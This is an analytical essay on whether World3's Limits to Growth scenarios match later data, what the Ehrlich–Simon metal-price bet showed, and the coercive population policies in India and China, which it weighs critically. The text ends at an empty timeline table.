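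The publicity made this worse. MacKenzie writes that many scientists disliked the book because the team had released it before peer review. Bailey says that in about 1990 he asked Forrester, whose earlier model was the basis for World3, what had gone wrong, and Forrester answered, "I think we stressed the physical resources side a little too much." Bailey is hostile to the book, but the remark fits it. Most of the technology runs end in pollution or hunger, yet the resource table and its notes fill five pages.

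The Club of Rome added a commentary at the end of the book that was more urgent than anything the MIT team had written. Its executive committee called for "rapid, radical redressment" of the world situation and said that a significant change of direction "must be achieved during this decade". The committee was setting a deadline for action, because delays meant that preventing a collapse in the next century might require action in the 1970s. Readers who skipped the chapter on delays could easily mistake this deadline for the date of the collapse.

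## Has the world followed the Limits to Growth scenarios?

Until about 2015, the world followed several of the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* at once. Population, food and industry grew roughly as the book's computer model, World3, had calculated. But scenarios with very different endings show almost the same growth until shortly before their peaks, and nearly all the data come from the years before they diverge. The good fit is therefore only weak evidence that a collapse is coming.

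### Turner's two comparisons

In 2008 Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the 1972 runs: the standard run, the stabilised world, and the run with all the technologies together, which he calls comprehensive technology. He checked the eight variables in the book's graphs, two of which have no obvious real-world measure. For resources he counted only fuels, assuming that metals would not run short. Experts disagree widely about how much fuel there was originally, so he used a low and a high estimate. In 2000 the world had 76 percent of its fuel left on the low estimate and 91 percent on the high one. For pollution he used the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1900.

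The table shows the percentage by which each run was above or below the data for 2000. A range means Turner used more than one measure or estimate. He treated a difference of up to 20 percent as a match.

| Variable | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | 15 | 5 | −30 |
| Death rate | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Food per person | −5 | 100 | 25 |
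| Industrial output per person | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Services per person | −5 to 30 | 35 to 80 | 45 to 90 |
| Resources left | −25 to −5 | 0 to 30 | −10 to 20 |
| Pollution | 15 | −55 | −55 |

The standard run clearly did best, but the other two runs missed mainly because they assume sweeping changes from 1975 that the world never made. The standard run got population right partly by luck, because its births and deaths were both too high and the errors cancelled. It also had less fuel left than even the low estimate.

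Turner then compared how fast each variable was changing in 2000, allowing a gap of up to 50 percent. The standard run was outside that range for the death rate, resources, pollution and some measures of services. Turner's own figures therefore don't support his claim that both levels and trends were within the uncertainty of "nearly all the data".

Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended the data to 2010 and again found that they matched the standard run most closely. On that run, industrial output per person would start to fall sharply around 2015, the death rate would rise from about 2020, and population would shrink by about half a billion a decade from about 2030. Turner suggested that the 2008 financial crisis might be an early sign of the collapse, although his industrial figures stopped in 2007. The economist John Quiggin (2014), in *Is global collapse imminent?*,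 described the 2015 date as "a pretty big call", with that year less than four months away.

Turner also looked for the mechanism behind the standard run's collapse. Oil extraction yields roughly 10 to 20 units of energy for each unit spent, so it uses 5 to 10 percent of the energy it produces. He took this as a rough measure of the share of capital used for extraction, and it agrees with the 5 percent that World3 assumes while resources are plentiful. But the standard run collapses because that share later rises steeply, and the world has not yet reached that stage.

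He had a reasonable answer to people who expected fracking to solve the problem. In another run, he assumed that new technology would keep extraction cheap until only about a tenth of the resource was left. The collapse still came, one or two decades later, and it was steeper because industry had grown larger and the resource was nearly gone.

### Herrington's update

Gaya Herrington repeated the test with data available in 2019. She first published it as a Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), under an earlier surname and with Turner as her thesis director. The journal version, *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021), attracted far more attention.

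She used the 2004 version of World3 and added a fourth run with doubled resources. She also added two variables, human welfare and the ecological footprint, which estimates how much of nature's productive capacity people use. For resources she used two sets of fossil fuel estimates, and in her thesis she added 21 metals. For pollution she used carbon dioxide and discarded plastic. She kept Turner's limits of 20 and 50 percent. She then counted the variables on which each run came closest to the data, and when runs tied, she credited all of them.

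The comprehensive technology run came closest on seven variables, doubled resources on six, the standard run on four and the stabilised world on three. On two variables no run was close enough to count. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth model* presents this result as proof that the model is "still prescient 50 years later". The result also shows that the standard run, the best known of the four, is no longer the closest match.

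Branderhorst's thesis also retested the original 1972 runs. The standard run was the closest match on three variables, down from six in Turner's 2014 comparison. It had 27 to 45 percent less of its resources left than the real world did, depending on the estimate, and was using them up two to five times as fast. This was true for all five estimates, including the one for metals. Resource depletion causes the collapse in the standard run, so this error matters more than a similar one in the birth rate would.

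Her counting method also doesn't show how large the misses were. The 1972 version of the comprehensive technology scenario did best in the retest, with four variables, even though it projected 67 percent more food per person than the world produced.

### Two runs that look the same

In the 2004 version of World3, pollution causes a collapse in the doubled-resources run. In the comprehensive technology run, living standards decline only moderately, as the cost of new technology rises. This table shows how far each run was from the most recent data, in percent, according to Herrington. Where a cell has several figures, they come from different measures of the same thing.

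| Variable | Doubled resources (collapse) | Comprehensive technology (no collapse) |
|---|---|---|
| Population | −5 | −5 |
| Birth rate | −10 | −10 |
| Death rate | 8 | 6 |
| Food per person | −14 | −12 |
| Industrial output per person | −7; 13 | −6; 13 |
| Services per person | 10; 11; 13 | 10; 11; 13 |
| Pollution | −20; 65 | −20; 64 |
| Resources left | −15; −11; −2; 15 | −15; −11; −2; 16 |
| Human welfare | −2 | −1 |
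| Ecological footprint | 19 | 18 |

The two runs never differ by more than two percentage points, while both are as much as 64 or 65 percent away from the data, so no one could tell them apart with measurements of this quality. Herrington acknowledges this and says a few more years of data could change her ranking. For human welfare, the comprehensive technology scenario ranked first only because its rate of change was off by 40 percent, while the others were off by more than the permitted 50 percent.

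One of her comparisons looks like a mistake. She gives the standard run and the doubled-resources run identical figures for resources left, reasoning that both begin at 100 percent in 1900. But if both worlds use about the same amount, the one that started with twice as much must have a larger fraction left. This variable should have been the best way to distinguish a collapse caused by scarcity from one caused by pollution.

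Neither Turner nor Herrington compared World3 with a simple extrapolation of the trends of 1970. Most of the variables changed smoothly over the period, so such an extrapolation might have matched the data nearly as well as the model did.

### Refitting the model

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, had a computer adjust 35 of World3's settings until the model matched up to 50 years of data on eight variables as closely as possible. Carbon dioxide again stood for pollution, and fossil fuel consumption stood for resources. They scored each version by its typical gap from the data, relative to the data's average, and gave more weight to the variables with better data. A lower score means a closer fit. The standard run scored 0.332, doubled resources 0.347 and the refitted version 0.272. The standard run therefore fit the data slightly better than doubled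 resources, the reverse of Herrington's ranking, although the two studies used similar data.

The refitted model collapses between 2024 and 2030 because resources run short. This date is doubtful because the refitting improved the match for industry and pollution but worsened it for food, resources and human welfare. Some of the new settings are also absurd. The share of people in the labour force rises from 75 to 102 percent, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry drops from ten years to about six months. The delay before pollution does harm grows from 20 years to more than 110, which helps to explain why pollution no longer causes the collapse.

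The computer search also produced different values for the resource stock depending on where it started, so the data do not determine the stock, which is the most important number. Nebel and colleagues warn that nobody should rely on the timing of the peak and that the model's equations hold only while the curves are rising.

Later data already cast doubt on the date. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a blog post from about two years later, plotted world vehicle production against the refitted curve for industrial output. The curve implied a significant slump by 2025, but vehicle production did not follow it. *Limits to Growth Update*, a post on another blog, credits the analysis to Berndt Warm and argues that it still supports the direction of the World3 runs, because growth in physical output is slowing. But growth also slows in the runs that do not collapse.

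### What would tell the runs apart?

Industrial output per person is the best early test of the standard run, which has it falling by now. Over the last five years of Herrington's data, output had practically stopped growing in that run but was still rising in the real world. A drop during a recession or pandemic would not be enough to confirm the run, because World3 does not represent such shocks. The drop would have to last about a decade, with a growing share of investment going into mines and wells. If output per person is still rising in the mid-2030s, the standard run is wrong about the timing by at least 20 years.

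That result would not rule out the other runs. With doubled resources, industry grows for about 20 years longer before pollution damages farmland and food runs short, so harvests in the 2030s and 2040s will be the main test of that run. The comprehensive technology run assumes that pollution emissions fall to 10 percent below their 2000 level by 2020 and 48 percent below it by 2040. Carbon dioxide emissions in 2020 were more than a third above their 2000 level, so the world has already diverged from that run on this point.

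Herrington treats the pollution collapse as the equivalent of climate change, but the two are only roughly comparable. In World3, pollution at 40 times its 1970 level shortens lives by only 10 percent. By 2000, the increase in carbon dioxide since 1900 was 2.7 times what it had been in 1970, and climate scientists expect serious harm long before it reaches 40 times. A climate disaster would therefore vindicate the general warning about pollution without showing that the model had pollution's effects right.

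In the standard run, people die younger, and the birth rate rises because birth control becomes harder to get. Falling life expectancy together with a rising birth rate would be strong evidence for that run, but so far the long-term trend is the opposite. A rising death rate or a peak in world population will be easy to misread as a collapse. The death rate will rise in ageing countries even if everyone lives longer, and world population will eventually peak because women are having fewer children.

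The death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964, and the UN's indices of human development and education began to fall. Nebel and colleagues thought these were the first signs of a downturn, but Covid-19 is a better explanation. By 2023 the death rate was back to about 8 per 1,000, and the human development index had recovered too.

### The economists' objections

The economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for bringing climate change into economic models, attacked this kind of modelling in 1973 and again in 1992. In his first paper, which was mainly about Forrester's earlier world model, he complained that "not a single relationship or variable" in the model came from real data. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that they had used historical data to set the model's numbers, though not with the statistical methods economists prefer. They also said Nordhaus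 had examined equations one at a time and so missed how they affect each other.

Nordhaus overstated his case, but the reply does not answer all of his criticisms. The link between pollution and life expectancy was still a guess, and the collapse in the doubled-resources run depends on it. The reply's argument about isolated equations is stronger, since an equation that looks wrong by itself can give reasonable results when the rest of the model constrains it.

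In 1992 Nordhaus reviewed the sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, and argued that scarce resources would slow growth by only a fraction of a percentage point a year, less than new technology would add. *Models of Doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex, had made the related objection that the MIT team underestimated human invention. The team has replied that growth still ends in several of its runs that assume faster innovation than the world has ever achieved.

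The economists have the stronger argument about technology. In the 1972 book, each technology improved once and the world still collapsed. In the 2004 version, technology can improve by 4 percent every year, and in the comprehensive technology run a moderate decline replaces the collapse. The modellers' own results therefore show that the outcome depends heavily on how fast technology improves and what it costs. Four percent a year for decades may well be too optimistic, but that has to be judged from economic history rather than from World3.

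The Sussex group's technical complaints were weaker. They judged World3 by standards meant for linear models, in which effects are proportional to causes, but World3 is nonlinear. They also found that it could not run backwards in time. Turner correctly replies that a model can run forwards properly without being able to run backwards, although a model that could reproduce the nineteenth century would deserve more trust.

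Other economists, including Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow, objected that World3 has no prices, which in a real economy lead people to use less of a scarce material or replace it. Turner answers that the model's links already reflect how economies responded to scarcity in the past, so it does not need to include prices separately. World3 also treats all resources as a single stock, which amounts to assuming that any resource can replace any other, and most economists would not claim that much substitution is possible.

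Herrington adds that real prices often fail to do what Solow expected. She cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, which consist mostly of damage that users do not pay for, equal 6.4 percent of world output. This argument is strong for pollution, which polluters can often cause for free, but weak for metals and oil, because producers bear the cost of scarcity themselves and so have good reason to respond to it.

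The last objection is that small changes in the model's assumptions greatly change its results. In the 1970s two critics, Vermeulen and de Jongh, altered three industrial settings by 10 percent from 1970 onwards and got very different curves. Turner repeated their experiment and found that collapse still occurred, but only after industrial output per person had stayed level for decades. He also argued that an oversensitive model could not have matched 40 years of data.

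He is right that overshoot and collapse survives this test, but his second argument fails. Nebel and colleagues changed some settings severalfold and still matched the past, so matching the past does not show that the settings are right. If a 10 percent change can delay the collapse by decades, nobody can use World3 to predict one in 2015 or between 2024 and 2030.

Branderhorst makes the fair complaint that none of these critics published a comparison of the World3 runs with later data. People who found the model persuasive made those comparisons, and much of the best evidence against the standard run comes from their work.

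### What is refuted and what is still open

The scenarios have so far been wrong mostly about dates. Turner put the turning point at 2015, but industry was still growing then. The original standard run used up its resources too fast on every estimate Herrington tried. The refitted collapse is due by 2030, but the industrial slump that should come first is already late. These errors count more against the later researchers than against the 1972 book, which gave no date for a collapse.

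The main conclusion of *The Limits to Growth* is that growth without a change of course ends in overshoot and collapse during this century. This cannot be tested against data until the model's scenarios diverge. The book did not claim that the world would collapse by 2000 or run out of oil by 1992, so those claims have no bearing on whether its conclusion is right.

It is also too early to judge the book's forecast that population and industrial growth would stop by 2072 at the latest. The UN expects world population to peak in the mid-2080s, so the population part of the forecast may be off by a little over a decade. But the UN expects growth to stop because people choose to have fewer children, which is much closer to what the MIT team hoped for than to what it feared.

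## What did Ehrlich's bet with Julian Simon show?

In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years, and he lost. Critics of environmental warnings have cited the result ever since. It is good evidence that Ehrlich misunderstood how markets respond to scarcity. But he could easily have won in another decade, and we can learn very little about famine or the climate from metal prices.

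### The terms

Simon issued his challenge in Social Science Quarterly. He offered to take Ehrlich's even-money bet that England would not exist in 2000 or, more realistically, to bet $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. Ehrlich could choose any materials whose prices governments did not control, including grain and oil, and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and his colleagues John Holdren and John Harte chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and ten years from 29 September 1980. Simon then cut the stake to $1,000, and HumanProgress reports that the three scientists complained about the reduction.

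The bet began with a hypothetical purchase of $200 worth of each metal at 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. Simon could win at most the metals' starting value, because prices cannot fall below zero, while Ehrlich's possible winnings had no limit.

By 1990 all five metals were cheaper in real terms. Tin and tungsten had fallen by more than 60 percent, copper by about 20 percent, and nickel and chromium only slightly, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). The whole basket had fallen by 36 percent. Consumer prices had risen by about 58 percent over the decade, so the original $1,000 of metals would have cost about $1,580 if their prices had kept up with inflation. They cost about $1,004, and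 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for the $576.07 difference. The cheque was in 1990 dollars and the original $1,000 was in 1980 dollars, so the basket did not lose 58 percent of its value, as some accounts imply.

The contract would also have cancelled the bet if the United States had been at war on 24 September 1990. American troops were already in Saudi Arabia, and the Gulf War began less than four months later.

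### Simon's theory of resources

Ehrlich reasoned that the ground holds a fixed amount of copper, so more people using more of it must make it scarcer and more expensive. Simon thought this left out what people do when a price rises. They use less of the material, search for new deposits, recycle, and invent substitutes. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), by a friend of Ehrlich's, gives the example of Bakelite, an early plastic that replaced ivory in billiard balls as ivory grew more expensive.

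Most economists would agree that these responses limit a price rise, but Simon argued that prices "eventually become lower than before the increased scarcity occurred" because the new methods and substitutes remain after the shortage ends (quoted in Resilience's *Lucky economists, unlucky scientists?*). He called human ingenuity the ultimate resource and welcomed population growth because he thought more people meant more ingenuity. This view later found support in the Reagan administration.

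The 1980s were not a clean test of this theory. Producing and consuming countries had supported the price of tin under an agreement that ran out of money in 1985. Tin's price fell partly because that support ended, and tin arguably should not have qualified under Simon's own terms. Metals were also unusually expensive when the bet began, after a decade of oil shocks and inflation. Ehrlich seems to have misread that peak in 1980 much as he had mistaken two bad harvests for a permanent decline in 1968.

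### Would Ehrlich have won in other decades?

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, buying equal dollar amounts of the five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. The real bet was among his 15 worst results, and the decade from 1998 to 2008 was his best.

*Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treated the bet as a short sale, in which an investor profits if an asset loses value, and simulated many possible paths for metal prices. The simulations gave Simon a 37 percent chance of winning and Ehrlich a 63 percent chance, according to the blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022).

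In an analysis on HumanProgress, Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy measured how long a blue-collar worker had to work to buy the metals, instead of using inflation-adjusted prices. Simon wins more often on that measure.

| Reanalysis | Bets compared | Simon wins | Ehrlich wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Ten years, 1900–2008 | 38.4% | 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 25 years, 1900–2008 | 40.5% | 59.5% |
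| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated | 37% | 63% |
| HumanProgress | Ten years, 1900–2019, in working time | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| HumanProgress | The same, without war years | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, by decade since 1900 | About half | About half |

These percentages are all less reliable than they look, because the bets overlap. Two bets that start a year apart share nine of their ten years, so the 99 bets that Kiel and colleagues counted contain only about ten independent decades, and either side could win six of those ten by chance.

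The arithmetic of the basket also favours Ehrlich whenever prices fluctuate. Suppose copper doubles in price over ten years and tin halves. His $200 of copper becomes $400 and his $200 of tin becomes $100, so he gains $100. If the reverse happens in the next decade, a new basket gains another $100, although both metals are back at their original prices. This probably partly explains why the results for baskets differ from the even split that Our World in Data found for single metals.

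Pooley and Tupy's changes favour Simon. Wages rise with productivity across the whole economy, so a metal can take less working time to buy even if it is becoming harder to mine. Working time is a sensible measure of what people can afford, but Simon and Ehrlich did not bet on it. The result that excludes war years is even weaker evidence, because it treats the War on Terror as a war and so leaves out much of the commodity boom of the 2000s, when Ehrlich would have done best.

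The choice of metals in 1980 mattered less than the decade the bet covered. Emmett and Grabowski found that Ehrlich would still have lost with a more varied basket, though it might have saved him a few hundred dollars. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, reached the same conclusion using an index of 42 commodities, which also fell between 1980 and 1990. For individual metals, a single year could change the result. Ehrlich would have won on both nickel and chromium if the bet had ended in 1989.

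Kiel and colleagues conclude that it is "wholly inappropriate" to use the bet to justify opposing environmental regulation, and they are right that one decade of prices is too little evidence for that. But their results do not show that Ehrlich was right about scarcity. He expected a steep and lasting rise in prices, which has not happened. The world now mines about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, yet according to Our World in Data, the real prices of the five metals have mostly fluctuated around the same level. This is strong evidence against Ehrlich's view but only partial support for Simon's, since Simon expected prices to fall. They have clearly fallen only relative to wages, by 87 percent between 1900 and 2019.

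### Prices up to 2026

If the bet had continued, Simon would have stayed ahead until China's industrial growth drove up prices in the 2000s. In 2010, chromium, copper and nickel cost more in real terms than in 1980. According to Kirchner, whose figures for tungsten end in 2019, only copper and chromium still did by 2024. The 42-commodity index was still below its 1980 level.

Prices have risen sharply since then. Copper reached a record $13,618 a tonne in January 2026 (S&P Global, 2026), compared with about $8,700 in 1980, in 2025 dollars. The World Bank (2026) reported that its index of metals and minerals hit a record in May, after conflict in the Middle East, setbacks at mines and government limits on output. That record is not adjusted for inflation. Tin was one of the metals leading the rise, but its 2024 price was still below its 1980 price of roughly $75,000 a tonne in today's money.

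Tungsten's price has changed the most. China restricted exports in February 2025, and that year the price of tungsten concentrate rose from $266 to $551 per metric ton unit, the trade's standard measure, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, that was almost exactly its 1980 price. A processed form of tungsten then rose from $675 at the end of 2025 to $3,185 in 2026, according to The Oregon Group, an investment site. If concentrate rose in proportion, Ehrlich's $200 of tungsten would be worth about $900 in 1980 dollars, and his copper, at its January price, about $300. He would then win a bet running from 1980 to 2026 even if the other three metals were worthless.

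This estimate depends on one site's figure for one metal, and it would not prove Ehrlich right even if it were accurate. Tungsten became expensive because a government restricted its sale, not because population growth had used it up. Simon's theory implies that the high price will lead to new mines and substitutes, and that the price will then fall.

### The second offer

After winning, Simon offered to bet again for up to $20,000. Ehrlich declined, but in 1995 he and the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider listed 15 trends and offered to bet $1,000 on each being worse in about 2004 than in 1994, as *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* recounts. They expected higher temperatures and more carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide, low-level ozone and Asian sulphur dioxide. They also expected less cropland, soil, rice and wheat, firewood and ocean fish per person, less tropical forest and fewer species. The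 remaining three trends were more deaths from AIDS, falling sperm counts and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

Simon refused because he thought these trends affected human welfare only indirectly. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the Olympics and his opponents wanted to bet on the weather or the condition of the track. He preferred to bet on life expectancy, illness, food supplies and purchasing power, and on deaths from skin cancer instead of the state of the ozone layer.

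Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won. By 2004, Ehrlich and Schneider were right about 11 of the trends and Simon about one, while the other three were too uncertain to call. With the latest data the researchers had, Ehrlich and Schneider were right about nine and Simon about three, again with three uncertain. AIDS deaths, for example, rose until about 2004 and have since fallen steeply.

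Simon would also have won nearly all the bets he preferred. World life expectancy increased by 2.6 years between 1994 and 2004, and by almost 4 more years by 2018. People had more calories and, counting farmed fish, ate more fish. The exception was skin cancer, which became slightly more common.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Truth Serum*, argues that Ehrlich and Schneider offered terms no sensible opponent would accept. Some of their predictions were indeed almost certain to come true without anyone being worse off. Cropland per person falls when population grows, even if harvests rise, and people burn less firewood when they can afford better fuel. Caplan also observes that the risk of losing money made Ehrlich much more careful, since these predictions include nothing like his earlier forecasts of mass starvation.

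But Simon's measures also had a serious weakness, because they register harm only after it has happened. Skin cancer can appear decades after the sun exposure that caused it, so a ten-year bet on deaths would have missed most of the effect of a thinning ozone layer. Carbon dioxide also does its damage slowly. The historian Paul Sabin, who wrote a book about the bet, pointed out in the Bangor Daily News (2013) that both men could be right, since the environment could change as Ehrlich expected while people's lives improved as Simon expected. On the whole, both have happened so far.

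### What metal prices can and cannot test

The 1980 bet tested whether growing demand would raise the prices of five metals within ten years. Ehrlich chose the metals and the period, so it is fair to count his loss against him. The loss doesn't count against *The Limits to Growth*, because its MIT team took no part in the bet.

Ehrlich's main forecast was about famine. If he had bet on grain prices instead, he would still have lost, since they also fell in real terms in the 1980s. But low grain prices don't rule out famine, because people who lose their wages can starve while food is plentiful, as happened in Bangladesh in 1974.

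Prices are an even poorer guide to ecological damage. Sabin gives the example of coal companies that remove whole mountaintops, which keeps energy cheap and destroys the landscape. A low price can therefore be a sign that the damage is getting worse. Nobody owns or sells a stable climate, so no price rises to signal that people are using it up or to reward them for finding a substitute. According to Legal Planet, Ehrlich came to see this as the main lesson of the bet, and admitted that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how strongly markets push commodity prices down. The same article says that he won in many respects, which is too generous, because he was right about the limits of markets but had bet on commodity prices.

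It is less clear whether prices would warn of a collapse. Lawn (2010) argues in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices show only how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how much is left in total. But mine owners who expected a severe shortage soon would hold back their metal to sell later, which would raise its price now. Low prices in 1990 are therefore some evidence that people with money at stake expected no shortage in the near future. They are much weaker evidence about the distant future. At 5 percent interest, money grows more than elevenfold in 50 years, so even an owner who was sure that copper would cost ten times as much by then would do better to sell it now and invest the proceeds.

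Donella Meadows recalled in a 1991 column that Ehrlich, after losing the bet, compared Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and says that all is well as he passes the tenth floor. The comparison would fit the standard run of World3, in which extraction stays cheap for decades before its cost climbs, so one would expect metals to be cheap in 1990. But if Ehrlich already thought in 1980 that prices would give no warning, he had no reason to bet that they would rise within ten years.

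## What harm did population-control policies do, and were the warnings to blame?

The population-control policies of the period did the most harm in India and China, where officials forced or pressured tens of millions of people into sterilisation or abortion. Neither book started these policies, but *The Limits to Growth* probably had some indirect influence on China's one-child limit, and Ehrlich argued publicly for compulsory sterilisation in India eight years before the Indian government tried it.

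### India's sterilisation drive

In June 1975 a court convicted India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, of electoral malpractice. She declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents without trial. Her son Sanjay took charge of a sterilisation drive that began in April 1976 and lasted about ten months. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) reports 8.3 million sterilisations in 1976-77, including 6.2 million vasectomies, up from about 1.5 million the year before. In September 1976 alone, doctors sterilised 1.7 million people, as many as in an average year of the previous decade, according to The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine.

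The central government gave each state a sterilisation quota, and the states pressured their employees. Econlib (2008) quotes the historian Matthew Connelly, who found that everyone from senior officials to train conductors and policemen had a quota to meet. Teachers could lose pay, promotion or their jobs unless they were sterilised or brought in enough other people. Other citizens needed a sterilisation certificate to get irrigation water, electricity, ration cards, rickshaw licences or medical care. District officers who met their targets received gold medals. Officials carried out nearly twice the national target of 4.3 million sterilisations.

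Some of the force was physical. Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, an essay by Scott Alexander, quotes an account in which police seized poor men at railway stations and bus stops, regardless of age or marital status. The World Bank gave India $66 million for its programme between 1972 and 1980, and Air & Space quotes the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, as saying that "at long last" India was dealing with its population problem. Indians voted Gandhi's party out in 1977, partly because of the sterilisations.

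Singh and Vincent compared districts where sterilisation rose most with other districts, before and after the sterilisation drive. They found no evidence that the drive reduced fertility, but murders rose by 17 percent and reported rapes by 33 percent in the districts with more coercion, and the difference in murders lasted until 2006. The murder figure is more reliable, because some of the increase in rapes may be due to more reporting. Comparing districts would miss any effect the drive had equally across the country. Still, female sterilisation was less common in the worst-hit districts decades later, so the drive may have put people off family planning.

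### Song Jian and the Dutch model

In the spring of 1975 Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, visited the Twente University of Technology in the Netherlands. His host, the young mathematician Geert Jan Olsder, ran out of conversation and took him for a beer. Song was immediately interested when Olsder described his group's research on population. Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT* tells this story from Olsder's recollections and reports that the Club of Rome had inspired the research.

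The Dutch group treated population as an engineer treats a machine that has to reach a target quickly. In Olsder and Strijbos, *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, the number of people of age *r* at time *t* is *p*(*t*, *r*), and a fraction *μ*(*r*) of them die per unit of time. Each group grows older and shrinks as its members die, so

∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂r = −μ(r)p

The planner controls only births, which add people at age zero. The planner must reduce the population to a chosen level as quickly as possible while keeping the working-age share above a fixed minimum.

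In Olsder and Strijbos's simplest example, everyone lives to the same maximum age, the younger half of the age range does the work, and workers must make up at least a third of the population. The planner can then reduce the population to an eighth of its original size within two lifetimes by halving births at once, again after half a lifetime, and a third time after a full lifetime. Olsder and Strijbos acknowledged that they had set no minimum level of fertility, and wrote that the paper was "not concerned with the social and political problems" of carrying out such a programme.

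Song's fast computers let him make such calculations much more quickly than China's demographers could. From 1979 his group projected the country's population a century ahead at different birth rates. China already had nearly a billion people, but the group claimed that its best population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, and that only a birth rate close to one child per woman would achieve this.

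The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who has studied these events most closely, concludes in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club of Rome's work and convinced China's leaders that his solution was the only one. Ugo Bardi disputes this in *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* (2022), a post on the blog The Seneca Effect. Greenhalgh had written that Song encountered the Club's ideas at a 1978 engineering congress in Helsinki, but Bardi found that the congress, which had 294 papers, had no session on population growth and listed no Club members as speakers. He adds that Song's published graph only extends population trends and is nothing like World3.

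Bardi is right about the graph, because Song's projections left out food, industry, resources and pollution. Bardi also doubts that Song was in Helsinki, but Olsder remembers meeting him there. Song seems to have got his sense of alarm partly from the Club of Rome and his mathematics from the Dutch group. The stabilised world in *The Limits to Growth* has two-child families, not a one-child limit.

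Evidence that Ehrlich influenced China is weaker. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Cruelty Is the Point*, written after his death, credits him with "inspiring" the one-child policy but gives no evidence. A Law & Liberty review of Greenhalgh's book on the policy says that Song also drew on *The Population Bomb*. That is possible, but it is a weak basis for blaming Ehrlich.

### Births fell before the one-child policy

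China's fertility fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, calculate that this drop made up at least 70 percent of the decline between 1970 and the 2010s. The one-child policy began in 1979 or 1980, so it cannot have caused most of the decline.

The earlier fall in births also involved coercion. In the early 1970s the Chinese government began a campaign called "later, longer, fewer". It required people to marry late and wait at least four years between births, and it allowed two children in cities and three in the countryside. Local officials tracked women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. They could also deny rations and schooling to children born over the limit. Whyte and colleagues think this coercion was the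 main reason births fell so fast. The State Council set its first targets for the campaign in 1971, a year before *The Limits to Growth* came out.

China's one-child policy added a great deal of suffering for little demographic gain. In 1983 doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, yet fertility went up and down for most of the 1980s. *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* (Whyte, 2015) cites a study which found that a two-child limit and marriage at 25 would have met the government's population target for 2000. Many rural parents needed a son to support them in old age, and some killed or abandoned newborn girls. From 1984 the government let most rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl.

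Chinese officials later claimed that the one-child policy had prevented 400 million births. The figure was based on projecting the slow 1950–1970 decline in the birth rate forward in a straight line, to 28.4 births per 1,000 people in 1998. In 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory limits, the average had fallen to 22 by 1998. The original estimate was only 338 million, and it covered the years from 1970, including the campaign that came before the policy.

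Greenhalgh disagrees with Whyte's group about how much Song mattered. She sees him as the policy's scientific architect. Whyte's group says that China's leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978 because they wanted income per person to grow faster, and that Song's projections gave them a scientific-looking reason. The group's account fits the dates better. But a calculation that makes an extreme policy look unavoidable can still do harm by silencing people who prefer a milder one, and a two-child limit was a realistic alternative.

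### What Ehrlich recommended

In about 1967, India's minister for family planning, Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed the compulsory sterilisation of men with large families, but the cabinet refused. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich argued that the United States should have supported the plan with "helicopters, vehicles, and surgical instruments" and sent doctors to train people to perform vasectomies. He wrote, "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause." He also said he was astounded by Americans who objected to "insisting on population control as the price of food aid", since many of them supported using military force abroad.

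Ehrlich told Air & Space that he was not responsible for the abuses, and the magazine says that he never advocated the programmes' brutality and discrimination. This is a weak defence, because a government cannot sterilise millions of unwilling men without brutality, and Ehrlich had warned that his programme would demand "many apparently brutal and heartless decisions". Demsas fairly objects that the tribute to Ehrlich in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences left these proposals out.

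Ehrlich does not seem to have changed his mind. When China announced the end of the one-child policy in October 2015, he called the decision "gibbering insanity" on Twitter, in capital letters, according to ChinaFile's *A Brutality Born of Helplessness* (2015). That year he also compared letting women have as many babies as they want to letting people throw garbage into a neighbour's yard.

### What came before the books

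| Year | Event |
|---|---|
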